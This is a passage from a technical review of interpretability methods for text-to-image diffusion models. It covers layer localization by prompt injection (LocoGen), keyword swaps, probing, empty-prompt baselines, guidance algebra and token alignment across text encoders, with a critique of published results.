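2. For each group and each pair, generate an image from the same starting noise as the original. The layers in the group receive $c'_i$ at every denoising step, and all the other layers receive $c_i$.
3. For styles and objects, compute the CLIP score between the image and the original prompt $T_i$. For facts, use the changed prompt $T'_i$ instead.
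4. Average the scores over all pairs. Select the group with the lowest average for styles and objects, or the highest for facts.
5. Repeat with different values of $m$, and keep the smallest one for which some group passes a chosen threshold.

For a style, the selected starting layer is therefore

$$j^* = \arg\min_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIP}\big(T_i, I_i^{(j)}\big)$$

where $I_i^{(j)}$ is the image that results when the group starting at layer $j$ receives the changed text. The altered text affects only the prompted prediction in classifier-free guidance, and the prediction without a prompt stays as it was.

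LocoGen tests only adjacent layers to keep the search small. In Stable Diffusion XL, the cross-attention layers form 54,740 groups of three, but only 68 of these consist of adjacent layers. However, this restriction means LocoGen cannot locate an attribute that depends on two distant layers together.

To choose $m$ for Stable Diffusion v1.5, Basu and colleagues started at layer 8 and widened the window from one layer to nine. The CLIP score stopped falling after two layers, so they chose $m=2$. For the other models, they searched near the same fraction of the total number of layers instead of starting from scratch.

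For styles and objects, searching for the lowest CLIP score can favour the window that damages the image most, because a low score does not show whether the image lost its style or its house. The rule for facts does not have this weakness, because the score rises only if the image comes to resemble the new prompt, which general damage is unlikely to achieve. This difference follows from the scoring rules, but the paper does not discuss it.

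### What the injected prompt leaves out

The weakness matters more because the paper describes the injected style prompt in two ways. The main text gives "An <object> in the style of painting", which removes the artist and keeps the object. The appendix gives only "a painting", both in its captions and in its description of the prompts. If the short version is correct, the prompt injected into the chosen layers omits the house as well as Van Gogh, and either omission could lower the CLIP score.

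The captions contain other mistakes: several name the wrong model, and two swap the replacements for the American president and the British monarch. The captions would be weak evidence by themselves, but the description of the prompts matches them. A replication should take the exact wording from the released code and, ideally, run both versions.

If losing the house had determined the result of the style search, that search would probably have selected the same layers as the object search. It selected different layers in Stable Diffusion v1.5 and XL, which is some evidence against this explanation. In v2.1, both searches selected layer 8, so the explanation is harder to rule out there.

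The object pairs also mix two kinds of contrast. Three pairs replace a specific character with a generic term ("Snoopy" with "dog", "nemo" with "fish" and "r2d2" with "robot"), while another replaces "cat" with "dog", a different kind of animal. An average over these pairs combines what distinguishes Snoopy from a generic dog with what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

For facts, the injected prompt replaces the office with the name of its holder, so "The President of the United States" becomes "Joe Biden" and "The British Monarch" becomes "Prince Charles". Because the new prompt already names the person, the model no longer has to connect the office with its holder. Judging from this design, a successful injection shows where the person's identity enters the image, but not necessarily where the model stores the fact about who holds the office.

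### The layers LocoGen found

Basu and colleagues applied the method to five models. The table gives the first layer of each selected window. OpenJourney is a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on images from the generator Midjourney, and DeepFloyd uses T5, a language model, as its text encoder.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
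| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 12 (Van Gogh), 16 (Monet) | varies by prompt | 12 (US president), 6 (British monarch) |

The windows contain two layers in Stable Diffusion v1.5 and OpenJourney, and three in DeepFloyd. The paper gives conflicting sizes for the other models. For style in v2.1, the main text gives two layers, but a figure caption and the appendix give three. For facts in XL, the main text gives three layers and the caption five.

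The layer numbers are also easy to misread. Stable Diffusion v1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers. If the count starts at one, the object window (layers 6 and 7) contains the last cross-attention layer before the middle of the UNet and the middle layer itself, and the style window (layers 8 and 9) contains the first two after the middle. But the appendix counts from zero and numbers the key and value matrices separately, so its indices run from 0 to 31, and index 8 refers to a layer in the first half of the UNet.

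OpenJourney has the same control layers as Stable Diffusion v1.5, which Basu and colleagues take as a sign that the locations of these layers depend more on a model's architecture than on its training data. The evidence is limited, because OpenJourney is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion and shares much of its training as well as its architecture.

DeepFloyd is the exception, because the relevant layers depend on the prompt as well as the type of attribute. Testing only one pair of artists would have been misleading for this model, since the layer windows for Van Gogh and Monet do not overlap.

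Five people then checked the results for every model except DeepFloyd. They compared 132 pairs of images, each an original and a version made by injecting the changed prompt into the selected layers. The pairs came from 11 prompts, with three images per prompt for each of four models, although the printed list contains "a town in the style of monet" twice. The main text reports a verification rate of 92.58 per cent, which the appendix defines as the share of ratings above 1 on a scale from 1 (the attribute had not changed) to 5 (it had changed as much as possible). This corresponds to 611 of the 660 ratings.

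A rating of 2 is weak evidence that a style is gone. For style, 90.28 per cent of ratings were at least 2, but only 37.50 per cent were at least 4 and 13.89 per cent were 5. Ratings of 4 or above were more common for objects (62.22 per cent) and facts (86.67 per cent). The injections usually changed the attribute, but they often removed a style only in part. The study describes no comparison with randomly chosen windows, and it did not test whether the rest of the image was preserved. It supports the claim that these layers affect the attributes, but it is weaker evidence that they do so more than other layers or without side effects.

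### Swapping a word that appears in the image

Lettering is convenient to swap because a program can read the result. Staniszewski and colleagues used prompts such as *A sign that says "<keyword>".* and replaced the keyword with one from another prompt, keeping the rest of the sentence, the template, the same. They searched for the relevant layers with 200 prompts. Half described simple signs, and half described more varied scenes, such as flowers in a garden with a word written among them.

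They tested one attention layer at a time, generating the image from the original prompt but giving that layer the text information from the prompt with the new keyword. In Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd IF, this is the kind of injection LocoGen uses. In Stable Diffusion 3, where text vectors change from layer to layer, they patched in the text keys and values from a run of the new prompt.

To measure the result, they used optical character recognition (OCR), which reads the letters in an image. They deliberately avoided OCR systems that also interpret the scene, because such systems tend to guess words from context. Precision $P$ is the share of recognised characters that occur in the keyword, and recall $R$ is the share of the keyword's characters that were recognised. The score combines them:

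$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Different words share letters, so an image with the wrong word still scores above zero. Letter order doesn't affect the score either, so "spot" would match "stop" perfectly. Staniszewski and colleagues therefore also report an edit distance, which depends on order.

They selected the layer with the highest average score for the new keyword and any other layer whose score was within a set margin of it. This gave three of 70 layers in Stable Diffusion XL (55, 56 and 57), one of 22 in DeepFloyd IF (17) and one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3 (10). These layers hold 0.61, 0.21 and 0.23 per cent of the models' parameters, respectively.

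They also injected the new keyword into increasing numbers of layers in Stable Diffusion XL. The recovery column below rescales their published scores so that no injection is 0 and injection into all 70 layers is 1. The last column gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between the new image and the original, where 1 means identical.

| Layers with the new keyword | F1, old keyword | F1, new keyword | Recovery | Similarity to original |
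|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| 55–56 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 55–57 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 10 layers | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 30 layers | 0.19 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| All 70 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

Changing three layers lowers the score for the old keyword to the level expected from shared letters, even though the other 67 layers still receive that keyword. This is strong evidence that the three layers determine which word appears. Changing more layers has little further effect on the lettering and alters more of the picture. Changing layer 55 alone has almost no effect, so a search over single layers could miss a group of layers that has an effect only when changed together. LocoGen's windows avoid that problem when the layers are adjacent.

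The experiment by Staniszewski and colleagues shows that three layers determine which word appears in the image. Their conclusion that less than one per cent of the parameters influence the text is too strong, because the rest of the network still has to draw the letters. A separate test supports the choice of layers. Training small additional matrices in these three layers improved Stable Diffusion XL's lettering, while doing the same in other groups of three worked much worse.

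### Varying the scene and the keyword separately

A keyword swap shows that a layer responds to the keyword, but not whether it also responds to the scene. To test this, Staniszewski and colleagues kept the original prompt in most layers and gave the localized layers one of three prompts: the original, the old scene with a new keyword, or a new scene with a new keyword. They measured the scene with CLIP and the keyword with OCR.

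| Model | Prompt in localized layers | CLIP, old scene | CLIP, new scene | F1, old keyword | F1, new keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Original | 0.727 | 0.436 | 0.354 | 0.206 |
| SDXL | Old scene, new keyword | 0.732 | 0.436 | 0.194 | 0.324 |
| SDXL | New scene, new keyword | 0.724 | 0.440 | 0.203 | 0.331 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Original | 0.721 | 0.453 | 0.554 | 0.244 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Old scene, new keyword | 0.729 | 0.453 | 0.260 | 0.475 |
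| DeepFloyd IF | New scene, new keyword | 0.721 | 0.465 | 0.275 | 0.452 |
| SD3 | Original | 0.675 | 0.443 | 0.544 | 0.231 |
| SD3 | Old scene, new keyword | 0.599 | 0.443 | 0.266 | 0.333 |
| SD3 | New scene, new keyword | 0.684 | 0.446 | 0.276 | 0.304 |

In all three models, the new keyword appears in the image, but the new scene does not. If the localized layers receive a prompt about a book cover while the others receive one about a road sign, the result is a road sign with the book cover's word on it. In Stable Diffusion 3, similarity to the old scene falls to 0.599 when the new prompt keeps that scene, but not when it changes it. This seems odd, and the paper does not explain it.

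The new keyword also transfers less completely in Stable Diffusion 3. If the original word's score indicates how well the model can write any word, the new keyword produces about 80 per cent of the possible gain in Stable Diffusion XL, 75 per cent in DeepFloyd IF and 33 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3. These figures are calculated from the table and do not appear in the paper.

Staniszewski and colleagues conclude that the localized layers use only the textual content of the prompt. Their test supports the slightly weaker claim that these layers cannot change the scene alone. They could still contribute to it, since all the other layers receive the old scene and may outweigh the few that receive a new one.

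The test can still show whether the selected layers change only the style or the object as well, which a plain keyword swap cannot. LocoGen could use it too, by giving the selected layers "A castle in the style of a painting" and the other layers "A house in the style of Van Gogh". If Van Gogh's style disappears and the house remains, the selected layers control the style without replacing the object.

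In another swap in the same model, Staniszewski and colleagues kept the words on the sign and changed only their style, to handwritten, neon, graffiti or comic lettering. Layer 10 of Stable Diffusion 3, which determines the content of the text, did not control its style. Changing the style took at least seven of the 24 layers and also changed much of the rest of the image, so style is not localized in this model the way content is.

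### Removing one word at a time

Like noise, deletion needs no replacement word, so an experimenter can apply it to every word in a prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) remove one word at a time from Stable Diffusion prompts while keeping the random seed fixed. They record cross-attention throughout denoising and turn it into maps of where each token contributes to the image. A "spike score" measures how far each attention head's distribution of token contributions diverges after the deletion. They report systematic patterns in how tokens relate to image regions and in which heads specialise.

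A score of this kind measures how much a head changes, not its causal effect on the image. Attention weights add up to one, so when a word is removed, its share goes to the remaining tokens. A head can therefore change considerably even if the word had little influence on the image. Restoring that head's clean activations in the run without the word would test whether the change affects the image.

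### A contrast without a swap

Every swap specifies the attribute in at least one of the prompts. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* that this is unsuitable for studying details that a prompt leaves open. For example, "a photo of a person" does not specify gender, yet most of the resulting images clearly show a man or a woman. Injecting "a photo of a man" specifies the gender, and so may hide how the model determines it when the prompt does not.

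The probing study compares many images generated from a general prompt with varying starting noise, which is the reverse of causal tracing. It saves each layer's activations and labels the finished images with a CLIP-based classifier. For each layer and denoising step, it then trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, probes were generally more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, with the best results near the middle of the network.

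An accurate probe shows that a layer contains information about gender, but not that the layer determines it. Zaleska and colleagues therefore shifted the activations along the direction that the probe had learned and measured how far the proportions of men and women remained from a reference distribution. The distance fell from 0.564 in the original model to 0.085 when they intervened after self-attention, but only to 0.365 when they intervened after cross-attention in the same blocks. The ordering was the same for age and race. With fine-tuning, self-attention was better for gender, and cross-attention was better for age and race.

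Zaleska and colleagues also tested whether a swap reproduces the process they wanted to study. They trained probes to distinguish images in which a man appeared by chance from images whose prompt asked for a man, and did the same for other attributes. Accuracy on new images ranged from 56.77 per cent for "sad" to 88.86 per cent for "younger", against 50 per cent for guessing. They conclude that the two cases involve distinct mechanisms, but because the prompts differ, a probe could succeed by detecting traces of the extra word. Directions learned from explicit prompts reduced the gender imbalance about as well as those learned from general prompts (0.087 against 0.089), although the general prompts kept the images closer to the originals.

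The contrast sometimes involves prompt changes too. The general prompts produced too few old people, so Zaleska and colleagues added prompts such as "a person with gray hair". For comparison, they ran an injection test that gave one cross-attention layer "image of a woman" while the others received a prompt such as "portrait of a doctor". This changes the gender but also drops the profession, and "a painting" may cause the same problem in LocoGen.

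Both approaches have been used to study the American president in Stable Diffusion XL. LocoGen replaced the office with "Joe Biden" and found a short window of cross-attention layers starting at layer 45. Zaleska and colleagues kept the prompt "a photo of the USA president", which produced several different presidents, and used probes to separate images of Barack Obama from the rest. They selected 20 of the 70 self-attention layers. Steering towards Obama succeeded in 83 of 100 images with those layers, 51 with 20 random layers and 91 with all layers. The two results are compatible because LocoGen tested only cross-attention layers and traced a name supplied in the prompt, while the probes traced a difference that came from the starting noise.

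## Using an empty or all-padding prompt

Any word that replaces "Van Gogh" adds its own content to the comparison. An experimenter can avoid choosing a replacement by blanking the whole prompt, but several inputs count as blank, and the choice between them matters under classifier-free guidance.

### Four kinds of empty input

The table lists the tokens that enter the text encoder for the empty string and the all-padding sequence, and the vectors that reach the denoising network for zeros and the average. T5, the other common encoder, ends a text with an end-of-sequence token and has no start token. FLUX uses it with 512 positions by default.

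| Baseline | CLIP, 77 positions | T5, 512 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded empty string | Start token, end-of-text token, 75 padding tokens | End-of-sequence token, 511 padding tokens |
| All padding (clean pads) | 77 padding tokens | 512 padding tokens |
| Zeros | 77 vectors of zeros | 512 vectors of zeros |
| Average text embedding | Mean over many prompts at each position | Mean over many prompts at each position |

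Stable Diffusion v1 pads prompts with the end-of-text token, so a tokenized empty string differs from an all-padding sequence only in the first position, where it has the start token. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, masked parts of Stable Diffusion's text embedding and generated images from the rest. Masking any single vector left the overall content intact, except for the start token's vector, which has no meaning of its own but which the model needs to produce an image. In CLIP the start token can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same for every prompt, and Yu and colleagues think the model learned to depend on that consistency. When a strictly all-padding sequence replaces the prompt, part of the change in the image may therefore come from the missing start token and not from the missing description.

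Replacing the text embeddings with zeros comes closest to removing the text's influence. If a cross-attention layer computes its keys and values without a bias term, zero vectors produce zero keys and values. Each image position then spreads its attention evenly over 77 zero values and receives no information from the text. In joint attention, however, zeroed text positions can become non-zero after the first layer. The encoded empty string supplies non-zero values from the start, and these can influence the image.

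An average embedding keeps whatever the averaged prompts have in common. It also mixes words with padding, because a position that holds a noun in one prompt can hold padding in a shorter one. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an average over part of the embedding in Qwen-Image, which wraps each prompt in a chat template and encodes it with a language model. Five template tokens remain after the prompt's own tokens, so even an empty prompt produces a sequence that contains tokens.

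Li and colleagues averaged the vectors at those five positions over 100 prompts and used the result in 40 other prompts, keeping each prompt's own words. The new images had a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals and a mean of 0.93. Most of the images below 0.90 differed only in details that the prompt did not mention, but a few did not preserve the object, the number of objects or their attributes. Many of the averaged prompts began with "a photo of", so they recomputed the average without that phrase and got essentially the same result.

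### What each pipeline uses for "no prompt"

In Stable Diffusion, $\varnothing$ is the encoded empty string. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook that follows the standard pipeline, pads the prompt to the encoder's full length and uses a guidance scale of 7.5, which corresponds to $w = 6.5$.

Stable Diffusion XL normally uses zeros. The documentation in MindSpore Lab's *stable diffusion xl*, a port of the Diffusers library, describes a setting, on by default, that forces the negative prompt embeddings to zero. (The negative prompt is the text, usually blank, that takes the place of $\varnothing$.) Depending on the code, explicitly passing an empty string may produce the encoder's output instead. The model also receives a pooled embedding, which will still contain information about the house unless it is blanked in the same way.

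Training code can handle empty prompts differently from the pipeline. DiffEngine, a third-party training library, replaces a chosen proportion of Stable Diffusion XL captions with the empty string and then encodes it. The proportion defaults to zero. A model fine-tuned this way may therefore be trained on encoded empty strings, or on no empty prompts at all, and then receive zeros when it generates images.

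Stable Diffusion 3 uses two CLIP encoders and T5, so "empty" must be defined for each encoder. The most reliable check is to save the tensors used for the unprompted prediction and compare them with those used in the corrupted run.

### Why guidance cancels

In the guidance formula, the corrupted run replaces $c$ with some blank input $c'$. If $c'$ is exactly the pipeline's own $\varnothing$, both predictions come from the same network with the same latent and the same text, and

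$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big] = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)$$

When the corrupted prompt is the same as the pipeline's unconditional input, the guidance strength $w$ cancels out, and the corrupted image is the one the model makes without a prompt or guidance. An experimenter can test for a mismatch by changing $w$. If the corrupted image also changes, the two inputs are different.

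The cancellation fails if the two blanks differ. Suppose the corrupted run of Stable Diffusion XL receives the encoded empty string, $e$, while the pipeline uses zeros for its unprompted prediction. The combined prediction is then

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, e) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, e) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, 0)\big]$$

and guidance exaggerates the difference between two ways of encoding nothing. The resulting image may look strange for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

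Even when the cancellation is exact, the clean run still has guidance and the corrupted run effectively has none, so the gap between their scores includes the effects of both guidance and the words. Repeating both runs at $w=0$ would separate these effects, but the clean image would follow its prompt less closely.

### Patching one guidance branch or both

The prediction with the prompt is the conditional branch, and the prediction without it is the unconditional branch. In a restored run, the experimenter can patch either or both. Suppose that at some step a patch changes the conditional prediction by $\delta_c$ and the unconditional prediction by $\delta_u$. The combined prediction then changes by

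$$(1+w)\,\delta_c - w\,\delta_u = \delta_c + w\,(\delta_c - \delta_u)$$

If the experimenter patches only the conditional branch, $\delta_u$ is zero and guidance multiplies the patch's effect by $1+w$. If both branches hold the same blank prompt and receive the same clean activations, their predictions change by the same amount, so guidance does not amplify the effect. The following invented values use $w = 6.5$ and treat each change as a single number, although it is actually an array.

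| Patch | $\delta_c$ | $\delta_u$ | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional branch only | 0.02 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Both, with the same clean activations | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Both, each with its own clean activations | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.0525 |

In the last row, each branch receives activations from its counterpart in the clean run. The clean unconditional branch holds information about the picture but not the prompt. In this example, the change of 0.015 shared by both branches is added once, while the remaining 0.005 is multiplied by 7.5. Guidance therefore amplifies mainly what the prompt adds, as it does in an ordinary run. Patching only the conditional branch also amplifies information about the picture, which could make a layer seem to carry a lot of text information when it mostly copies the picture. These results follow from the formula, not from a published comparison, and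 they apply to a single step. After that step, the latents diverge and the effects no longer add up so simply.

The restored-run equation from Basu and colleagues applies the patch to both branches, but their replacement equation does not specify which branch of the clean run supplies the activations. Their conditional branch contained a noised caption rather than an empty one, so some guidance remained in either case. Many programs compute the two branches as one batch, so whether the patch reaches one branch or both depends on whether the code overwrites half the batch or all of it. Researchers replicating the method have to settle which branches supply and receive the activations before comparing effect sizes.

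### Models that run without guidance

Distilled models learn to reproduce a larger or slower model's output in fewer steps. SDXL-Turbo and FLUX-schnell normally make one prediction per step, with no unconditional branch. FLUX-dev also makes one prediction per step, but takes the guidance strength as an additional input. These models therefore have no guidance term that cancels when the prompt is blank, and no explicit factor of $1+w$ that multiplies the effect of a patch.

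This simplifies the experiment but does not remove the influence of guidance. A model trained to imitate guided predictions may have the amplification built into its weights, where the experimenter cannot turn it off. If its training included empty prompts, guidance had no effect on the teacher's predictions for them, and the student learned an ordinary unguided prediction. Otherwise a blank prompt is outside the student's training data, and the corrupted run may be as unnatural as one with noise added to the embedding. Effect sizes in SDXL-Turbo and Stable Diffusion XL are therefore hard to compare.

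### What the empty prompt measures

Blanking the prompt "A house in the style of Van Gogh" removes the house, the style, any layout the words imply and the grammar connecting them. A restored layer may bring back any of these. Separate scores for "a house" and "a Van Gogh painting" can distinguish the object from the style. Grammar is harder to isolate because its effect is visible only in prompts such as "a red cube on a blue sphere", where reordering the words changes the picture described.

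Like adding noise, using an empty prompt requires no replacement word. The same corrupted image can also be used for every prompt that shares a starting noise, but this saves little computation. For the 1,344 captions and 70 layers of the 2023 study, it would replace 1,344 corrupted images with one, while the 94,080 restored images would still have to be generated.

A blank prompt can also be an input the model normally receives, since ordinary guidance uses one at every step. This is an advantage over a noised embedding if the experimenter uses the same blank as the pipeline. Blanking the prompt also makes the image match the original prompt much less, which makes the recovery score more stable. In *Padding Tone*, images made from clean pads in FLUX-schnell scored 0.10 against the prompt, compared with 0.33 for images made from the full prompt.

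The large gap is also the main weakness, because a restoration could have so many explanations. An empty prompt is also a more neutral reference for some prompts than for others. Li and colleagues found that Qwen-Image turns an empty prompt into a generic human portrait, presumably because its training images contain so many people. This corrupted image would already match much of "a portrait of a man" but almost nothing in "a house". Suppose the portrait prompt scores 0.22 when corrupted and 0.28 when clean, and the house prompt scores 0.12 and 0.30. A layer that adds 0.03 to both would have a recovery of 0.50 for the portrait and 0.17 for the house.

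The default image can also hide damage. Li and colleagues generated "An apple" while copying attention heads from a run of "A banana". When they started with the heads that attended most to the prompt's words, the apple changed into the default portrait, not a banana. Starting instead with the heads that attended least, they got a banana after copying about 18 per cent of the 1,440 heads. With a banana as the target, they could tell a successful transfer from a loss of the apple. Injecting an empty prompt into some layers of a clean run offers no such check, because the portrait is the expected result whether the layers lost their information or stopped working.

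Weak information may also have no visible effect below some threshold. When Li and colleagues used the averaged template vectors, the failed images showed the same portrait, and stronger guidance mostly restored the intended object. They suggest that the model returns to its default when the prompt's meaning is too weak to affect the image at low guidance. If the same holds for patched layers, an experimenter who puts identical activations into both branches could miss a layer that carries the object, because guidance no longer strengthens it.

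### Experiments with an empty baseline

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) used clean pads as the baseline for patching, mainly in the T5-based FLUX-schnell. They encoded a full prompt and an all-padding prompt separately, then kept the full prompt's vectors at a few positions and replaced the rest with clean pads. The resulting image shows what the kept vectors can convey by themselves. In their example, T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced the bird.

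The experiment covered 1,053 prompts, with five images each, and used a vision-language model to check whether the object or attribute was present. In 89 per cent of cases, at least one token was enough on its own to produce the whole item. When no single token was enough, the item was usually also missing from the image generated from the full prompt. Among items of two or more tokens, 52 per cent of the tokens could not produce the item alone.

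Kaplan and colleagues then replaced only those weaker tokens with clean pads. Across 339 prompts, the share of images that matched their prompts rose from 83.48 to 87.02 per cent, a net gain of 12 prompts. The weaker tokens were therefore mostly dispensable, though the improvement is based on few cases.

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether one item's vectors contain another item by comparing two images, one generated from the item's vectors as encoded in the full prompt and the other from the item encoded alone. The comparison should exclude anything the model adds by default, including the picture that a blank background produces, because they counted only content that appeared in the first image and not in the second. They found such content in 10.65 per cent of 15,950 pairs. In "a pool by a table", for example, the vector for "pool" produced a pool table.

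These results locate information among token positions at the encoder's output, not among the layers of the image generator. *Training-Free Inpainting Across Domains with a Frozen Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2026) uses part of the same comparison but patches no layers. It fills in missing regions of images once with the correct prompt and once with an empty one, in 175 matched pairs. CLIP scores were significantly higher with the correct prompt. The difference between the two scores is the total effect of the text, which is the denominator of a recovery score.

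*TexTailor* (2026) disables the text condition in individual blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, and doubles it in a separate test. A disabled block could receive zeros, an encoded empty string or no text positions at all, and this choice could change which blocks appear to depend on the prompt. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* uses a narrower contrast for attribution patching on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, changing one named attribute. None of these experiments restores single layers of an image generator with an empty prompt as the baseline, so the effect of this baseline on a layer-by-layer trace can only be inferred.

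## Aligning prompts that split into different numbers of tokens

Replacing a subject word can change the number of tokens in a prompt. For example, "Van Gogh" takes at least two tokens, while "Monet" may take only one. Every token after the replacement then shifts position, so patching text vectors by position copies them between unrelated words. Adding noise to the embedding avoids this problem because it leaves the tokens in place.

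### A pair that does not line up

The effect is clearest when the subject comes early in the prompt. T5, the main text encoder in FLUX, splits "pelican" into three tokens, while Kaplan and colleagues treat "dog" as a single token. The table below uses "The dog near the house" as the clean prompt and "The pelican near the house" as the corrupted prompt. It is partly schematic because it assumes each of the other words takes one token.

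| Position | Clean run | Corrupted run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The | None |
| 2 | dog | pe | Subject |
| 3 | near | lic | Subject, where "near" was |
| 4 | the | an | Subject, where "the" was |
| 5 | house | near | "near" has moved from 3 |
| 6 | End-of-sequence token | the | "the" has moved from 4 |
| 7 | Padding | house | "house" has moved from 5 |
| 8 | Padding | End-of-sequence token | Moved from 6 |
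| 9–512 | Padding | Padding | 504 padding tokens in total, down from 506 |

If CLIP, which adds a start token, split these words in the same way, its end-of-text token would move from position 7 to position 9, and the number of padding tokens would fall from 70 to 68.

Suppose the experimenter tries to restore the dog by copying the clean vector at position 2 into the corrupted text embedding. The sequence is now "The", "dog", "lic", "an", "near", "the", "house". Because "lic" alone can produce a pelican, the restored prompt probably describes both a pelican and a dog. Copying positions 2 to 4 removes every token of "pelican", but it also copies "near" and "the", so the prompt becomes "The dog near the near the house".

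Both mistakes are easy to overlook. Padding gives the two sequences the same length, so code that copies vectors between them runs without an error and still produces an image.

Token alignment matters only when an experiment treats text positions separately, for instance by restoring one token inside the encoder or copying the attention weights for one word. Restoring a whole UNet layer, as in the 2023 tracing of Stable Diffusion, needs no alignment because the number of image positions does not depend on the prompt.

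### Differences that remain at equal length

Two prompts with the same number of tokens have their words in the same positions, but the encoded vectors for those words can still differ. Suppose "cat" replaces "dog" in a prompt that begins "The dog", and both words take one token. In CLIP, only the vectors for the start token and "The" are certain to stay the same, and the other 75 can change. In T5, attention runs in both directions, so all 512 vectors can change.

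Using FLUX, Kaplan and colleagues got a pool table from the vector for "pool" in "a pool by a table". When they changed "table" to "chair", the vector for "pool" produced a swimming pool, even though "pool" came before the changed word. CLIP could not produce this effect with the same word order, because "pool" cannot attend to "table".

Their larger comparison fits this account. Among the 1,699 cases in FLUX-schnell where one item's vectors contained another item, earlier items influenced later ones about as often as the reverse (835 and 823 cases). The image generator SANA uses Gemma, a language model in which tokens attend only to earlier ones. In "a black baseball hat with a flame decal on it", "black baseball" affected the vector for "hat", but "hat" did not affect "black baseball". One item influenced another in 17.45 per cent of item pairs in SANA, compared with 10.65 per cent in FLUX-schnell.

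Restoring a word next to the subject can therefore bring back some information about the subject, even in a perfectly aligned pair. Because CLIP's attention is one-directional, all vectors before the subject should be identical in the clean and corrupted runs, apart from rounding. If they differ, the experimenter has probably misaligned the prompts or changed something else.

### Several encoders and the pooled embedding

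Many newer models encode the prompt with more than one encoder. Stable Diffusion XL uses two CLIP encoders, CLIP-ViT-L and OpenCLIP-ViT-G (Basu et al.). Both split text into the same tokens, and the model joins their vectors at each position, so one alignment works for both. Stable Diffusion 3 adds T5 and places its sequence after the CLIP sequence, so each subject occupies two spans, which can have different lengths.

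Suppose that CLIP, unlike T5, has a single token for "pelican". The dog and pelican prompts would line up in the first 77 text positions of Stable Diffusion 3, but not in the T5 part, where "near" would move from position 80 to 82. An experimenter who checks only the CLIP tokenizer would miss the misalignment. Tokenizers do differ in how often they split words. For example, Kaplan and colleagues found fewer multi-token items in SANA, whose encoder has a larger vocabulary than T5 or CLIP.

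The prompt can also affect the image through the pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the prompt. Stable Diffusion XL takes this vector from the larger of its CLIP encoders, and Stable Diffusion 3 combines the vectors from each of its CLIP encoders. In FLUX, T5 supplies the text sequence and CLIP supplies only the pooled embedding. These models combine the pooled embedding with the signal for the current denoising step, so it influences the layers without passing through the text positions in attention.

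A pooled embedding has no token positions to align, but the experimenter still has to corrupt it. If the experimenter removes "Van Gogh" from the T5 sequence in FLUX but CLIP still encodes the original prompt, the corrupted run still receives a pooled embedding of a prompt that names him. The gap between the clean and corrupted scores may then be too small, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the text sequence matters little.

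Injection experiments can also leave the pooled embedding unchanged. As described, LocoGen and the keyword swaps by Staniszewski and colleagues change only the text that attention layers use. This does not bias a comparison between layers much, because the pooled embedding is the same for all of them, but it may keep part of an attribute in the image.

The pooled embedding seems to have little effect on lettering. Injecting a new keyword into all 70 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion XL was enough to remove the old one, so any trace of the old keyword in the pooled embedding could not make the model write it. A style might survive more easily, since one summary vector could convey a painterly look without having to spell a word, but none of the studies described here tested this.

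Using several text encoders also complicates restoration. Basu and colleagues found no single causal state in the text encoders of Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, and they conclude that such a state arises only when a model uses a CLIP encoder by itself. The Stable Diffusion XL result may have a simpler explanation. If both encoders receive the corrupted prompt, restoring a state in one leaves the other corrupted, so no single state can repair the whole text input. This explanation does not cover DeepFloyd, which uses only T5.

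To test whether a corruption covers every route by which the prompt reaches the network, an experimenter can take a clean run and replace all the known text inputs with those from the corrupted prompt, in every layer and at every step. With the same starting noise, the resulting image should match the one from an ordinary run of the corrupted prompt. If the images differ by more than rounding can explain, part of the original prompt is still reaching the network. This test is a suggestion based on how the models work, not an established protocol.

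### Choosing or making pairs of equal length

The simplest remedy is to discard prompt pairs whose token counts differ. Garg and Beck (2026) did this in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a study of how language models recover from damaged prompts. They tested four kinds of damage but patched activations only for replaced words and misspellings, because deleting words or inserting irrelevant sentences changes the number of tokens. They then excluded any remaining pair in which the clean and corrupted prompts had different lengths.

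The extra check was necessary. Garg and Beck say in one place that replacement preserves length and in another that it changes the number of tokens. Both can be true of different examples, since they used short function words such as "the" as replacements, and the original word may have had several tokens.

Filtering out prompt pairs with different token counts changes what an experiment can test. Deletion was one of the two most damaging corruptions in Garg and Beck's tests, but their patching results do not cover it. In an image experiment, filtering would favour common names that fit into one token and remove many rarer ones. For Stable Diffusion 3, the two prompts would need matching token counts in both CLIP and T5. If 60 per cent of pairs passed each check, and the checks were independent, only 36 per cent would pass both.

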